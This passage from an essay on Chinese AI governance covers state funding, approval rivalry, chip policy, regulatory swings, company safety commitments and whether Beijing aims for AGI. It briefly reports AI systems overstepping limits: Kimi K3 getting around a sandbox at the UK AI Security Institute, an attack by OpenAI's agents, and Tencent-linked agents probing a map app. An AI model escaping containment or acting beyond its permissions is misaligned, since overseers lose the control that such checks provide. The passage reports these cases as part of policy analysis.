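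The state also funds the growth of AI companies. Investors backed by the central government started a national AI fund of about 60 billion yuan in early 2025. That March, the developer Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai, announced investments from state-backed companies in Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu within a few weeks of each other. Cities compete to attract AI companies for jobs, taxes and prestige. *China's AI Landscape* concludes that private companies drive AI development and that local governments compete for them with funding.

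This rivalry affects approvals too. Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* (2026) advertises that the city has more than 200 registered models, 30% of the national total. The city also gives companies individual guidance to help them file faster. The local office that checks models is therefore part of a government that wants more of them approved. That may be harmless when the guidance only explains the paperwork, but it makes the office less likely to delay a model for long over safety concerns.

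China's chip policy is meant to make its AI developers faster in the long run by ending their dependence on US suppliers, but for now it can slow them down. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek, encouraged by the authorities, had tried to train a new model on Huawei chips and run into persistent technical problems, which delayed the launch. A delay like this adds little time for correcting AI mistakes, because the engineers spend it making the chips work. Almost all the Chinese AI researchers interviewed for Lawfare complained that they lacked advanced computing power, a shortage due in large part to US export controls.

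### Zhang's account of the swings

In *High Wire* (2024), Angela Zhang explains why the Chinese government alternates between leaving companies alone and cracking down on them. As long as leaders want growth, lower officials are lenient and companies lobby to keep them lenient, so problems build up. Once a problem becomes a crisis and the leaders show concern, many agencies act at once to prove their loyalty, and together they go too far. When this frightens investors and hurts the economy, the leaders signal that agencies should ease off.

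| Period | What officials did | Position in AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2020–2022 | Cracked down on internet platforms | AI was not the main concern |
| 2022–2023 | Promised support as shares and growth fell | ChatGPT put the United States clearly ahead |
| 2023–2025 | Softened the draft rules for chatbots and made filing easier | US models stayed ahead |
| 2026 | Added rules for agents and humanlike services, and proposed export controls | US models were still months ahead |

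The crackdown began to ease in March 2022, when a vice-premier promised support for the markets. This was eight months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so fear of losing an AI race to a rival state cannot explain the change, and slow growth is a better explanation.

Rivalry between states and competition between firms may both have influenced China's 2023 rules for chatbots. An early draft would have required all training data to meet the party's information controls. The New York Times' *Move Fast, but Obey the Rules* reports that this would have set Chinese companies back by months. Regulators softened the rules within three months, after companies and government research institutes objected, according to Tech Jacks Solutions. The government gave up a restriction that would have slowed training but kept its power to test chatbots' output. In a later article on AI regulation, Zhang writes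 that the state also invests in AI companies and buys from them, which makes strict regulation less likely.

Zhang's account only partly fits the tightening of 2026. Xi's July speech may have been the kind of signal that prompts many agencies to act. On 3 November the state planning agency said it was speeding up legislation to regulate AI from development to use. SBS's *중, '통제 불능' 우려 확산에 AI 규제 강화*, a South Korean report, says developers will have to disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities. But officials also plan transition periods and room for experiments, according to Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn về quản lý*, and the export rules would exempt AI technology that is already public. So far the tightening looks more careful than the 2020 crackdown, perhaps because officials remember the harm that crackdown did.

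If Zhang is right, China would impose few restrictions on AI before a serious accident, then sudden and severe ones afterward. That would be a poor way to protect the time available to correct mistakes, because companies would have too little reason to look for faults early and then might have to shut down services before they could study what had gone wrong.

### What Chinese developers do about frontier safety

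In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent, Zhipu and DeepSeek, signed voluntary safety commitments drawn up by a state-backed industry alliance. Their promises included setting up safety teams and testing their models for serious risks. A second round in July 2025 put slightly more emphasis on frontier risks, but DeepSeek did not take part, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*. At the Seoul AI summit in 2024, developers had agreed to publish their own safety frameworks. The article found that no Chinese company had fulfilled the promises it made there; companies elsewhere had a mixed record.

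Research institutes have done more on safety than the companies. The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory worked with Concordia AI, a Beijing safety organisation, on a framework that separates early warning signs from levels of risk at which a project should stop. It also published tests of frontier models. Such a framework gives people more time to correct mistakes only if a developer stops when its model reaches a limit, and the laboratory cannot make Alibaba or Moonshot stop.

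In May 2026, the newsletter *AI Safety in China* reported that Concordia AI's independent tests showed safeguards against misuse improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. In August it reported that several models had crossed an important risk threshold. Concordia, which publishes the newsletter, includes foreign models in its tests, so these results do not describe Chinese companies alone. Late in 2025 the newsletter covered a report in which a major state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control over AGI as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely soon. The same think tank found that most coding models it tested lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks.

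In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) describe Chinese laboratories as treating safety mainly as compliance. We would expect this if companies spend their effort on the tests that decide whether they can launch.

ChinaTalk found that Chinese laboratories tend to release models soon after training, which suggests that they spend less time testing them than US developers do. Open weights make this more serious, as Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 shows. The company unveiled the model on 17 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July, according to Scientific American. That left at most ten days to learn from public use before anyone could copy the model, less than one round at the illustrative pace. In August the model got around a sandbox at the UK's AI Security Institute. Moonshot could correct later versions but not recall copies that people had already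 downloaded.

The release dates do not show how long Moonshot tested K3 in private. Publishing weights also lets outsiders find and fix faults that the company missed. Hugging Face used one of Z.ai's open models to investigate the attack by OpenAI's agents, after more restricted US models proved less useful.

Some Chinese companies have begun to act more cautiously. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights because of cybersecurity risks. Z.ai says its models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), so it had good reason to worry about misuse. Moonshot has limited what Kimi can do in cyberattacks, and ByteDance has created a safety department. It is unclear how much these companies acted out of concern about harm and how much to avoid trouble with officials.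 RANE's *China Beijing Explores Potential Export Restrictions on Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that the government had already met AI companies by early July to discuss restricting exports of advanced models.

Chinese companies have disclosed less about accidents than OpenAI and Anthropic have. In October, investigators reported that agents linked to Tencent had been seeking information from a map app. Tencent said the activity came from tests of other companies' models and that it had found no evidence of deliberate targeting. Kyle Chan of Brookings told AFP that Chinese laboratories are "scared of revealing things that might hurt their reputation", which is already a problem for them abroad.

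### Whether Beijing wants AGI or wide use of AI

If the Chinese government is racing to build AGI, it has a strong reason to let developers shorten their tests. If it mainly wants factories, hospitals and offices to use AI, it can gain more from reliable models, although rapid adoption also brings risks.

The better public evidence suggests that the Chinese government is aiming for wide use of AI. The AI Plus plan sets targets for adoption, not for reaching AGI before the United States. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that after DeepSeek released its R1 model, the government increasingly treated AI as a source of economic growth and encouraged its spread, while also investing in self-sufficiency. *AI focus shifts to application and regulation* (China Daily, 2026) covers a report that describes a move from developing technology alone towards using and regulating it. China Daily is a state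 newspaper, so the article is better evidence of the official message than of what officials say in private.

Other evidence suggests that the party and some Chinese firms are pursuing AGI. In April 2023 the party's Politburo called for attention to the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI. William Hannas and colleagues at Georgetown University argued in *Wuhan's AI Development* (2025) that China is pursuing AGI partly through robots and other systems that learn from the physical world. Observers who look only at large language models could miss this work. DeepSeek's founder has said that AGI is his company's aim, and Alibaba's chief executive has spoken of going beyond it to superintelligence. In September 2026 Alibaba announced plans for models with five to ten trillion parameters.

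A Chinese company's ambitions can differ from the state's plans, and neither shows what China can do. Qian warns in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that Americans often mistake Chinese ambitions for achievements. The largest known Chinese training runs used about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations, a fifth of the threshold in the draft export rules. A government making an all-out attempt at AGI would probably concentrate scarce chips in one or two projects, and there is no public sign that China is doing so. But a chip shortage limits the size of training runs whatever the government wants, and public estimates might miss a secret project.

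The aim of spreading AI widely and the aim of building AGI may also lead to the same behaviour. A government that wants AI used everywhere can fund companies that want to build AGI, and those companies can sell useful products to pay for larger models. Beijing would then be speeding up the race to AGI without having chosen to join it.

### What China shows about a strong state

China's experience supports the claim that a government can restrain powerful companies. Regulators stopped Ant's share sale, and companies must satisfy them before launching any public chatbot. No US agency has comparable power over all the country's AI developers.

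There is much less evidence that the Chinese state will use its power over AI firms to give developers more time to correct mistakes. Chinese officials have mostly restrained companies over political content, market power, harm to children and the transfer of technology abroad. Like US officials, they have not required every frontier developer to wait while someone checks a model for signs that it might escape control.

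Beijing has regulated AI even when a foreign rival was ahead. It kept its content tests after ChatGPT appeared and added rules in 2026 while US models still led. But when the 2023 draft threatened to delay training by months, the government backed down. This suggests that it is more willing to accept delays that protect the party's authority than delays that slow development of China's best models.

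The evidence is weaker than it looks, because Beijing may not yet have had to choose between safety and keeping up with the United States. A shortage of chips already slows Chinese companies, and some people in the industry think Chinese models are not advanced enough to go badly out of control. The planned law will be a better test, because it may require developers to test for loss of control before they publish a model's weights. If officials then hold back a leading model that fails while the United States is still ahead, China will have put safety ahead of competition, which many people think state rivalry prevents.
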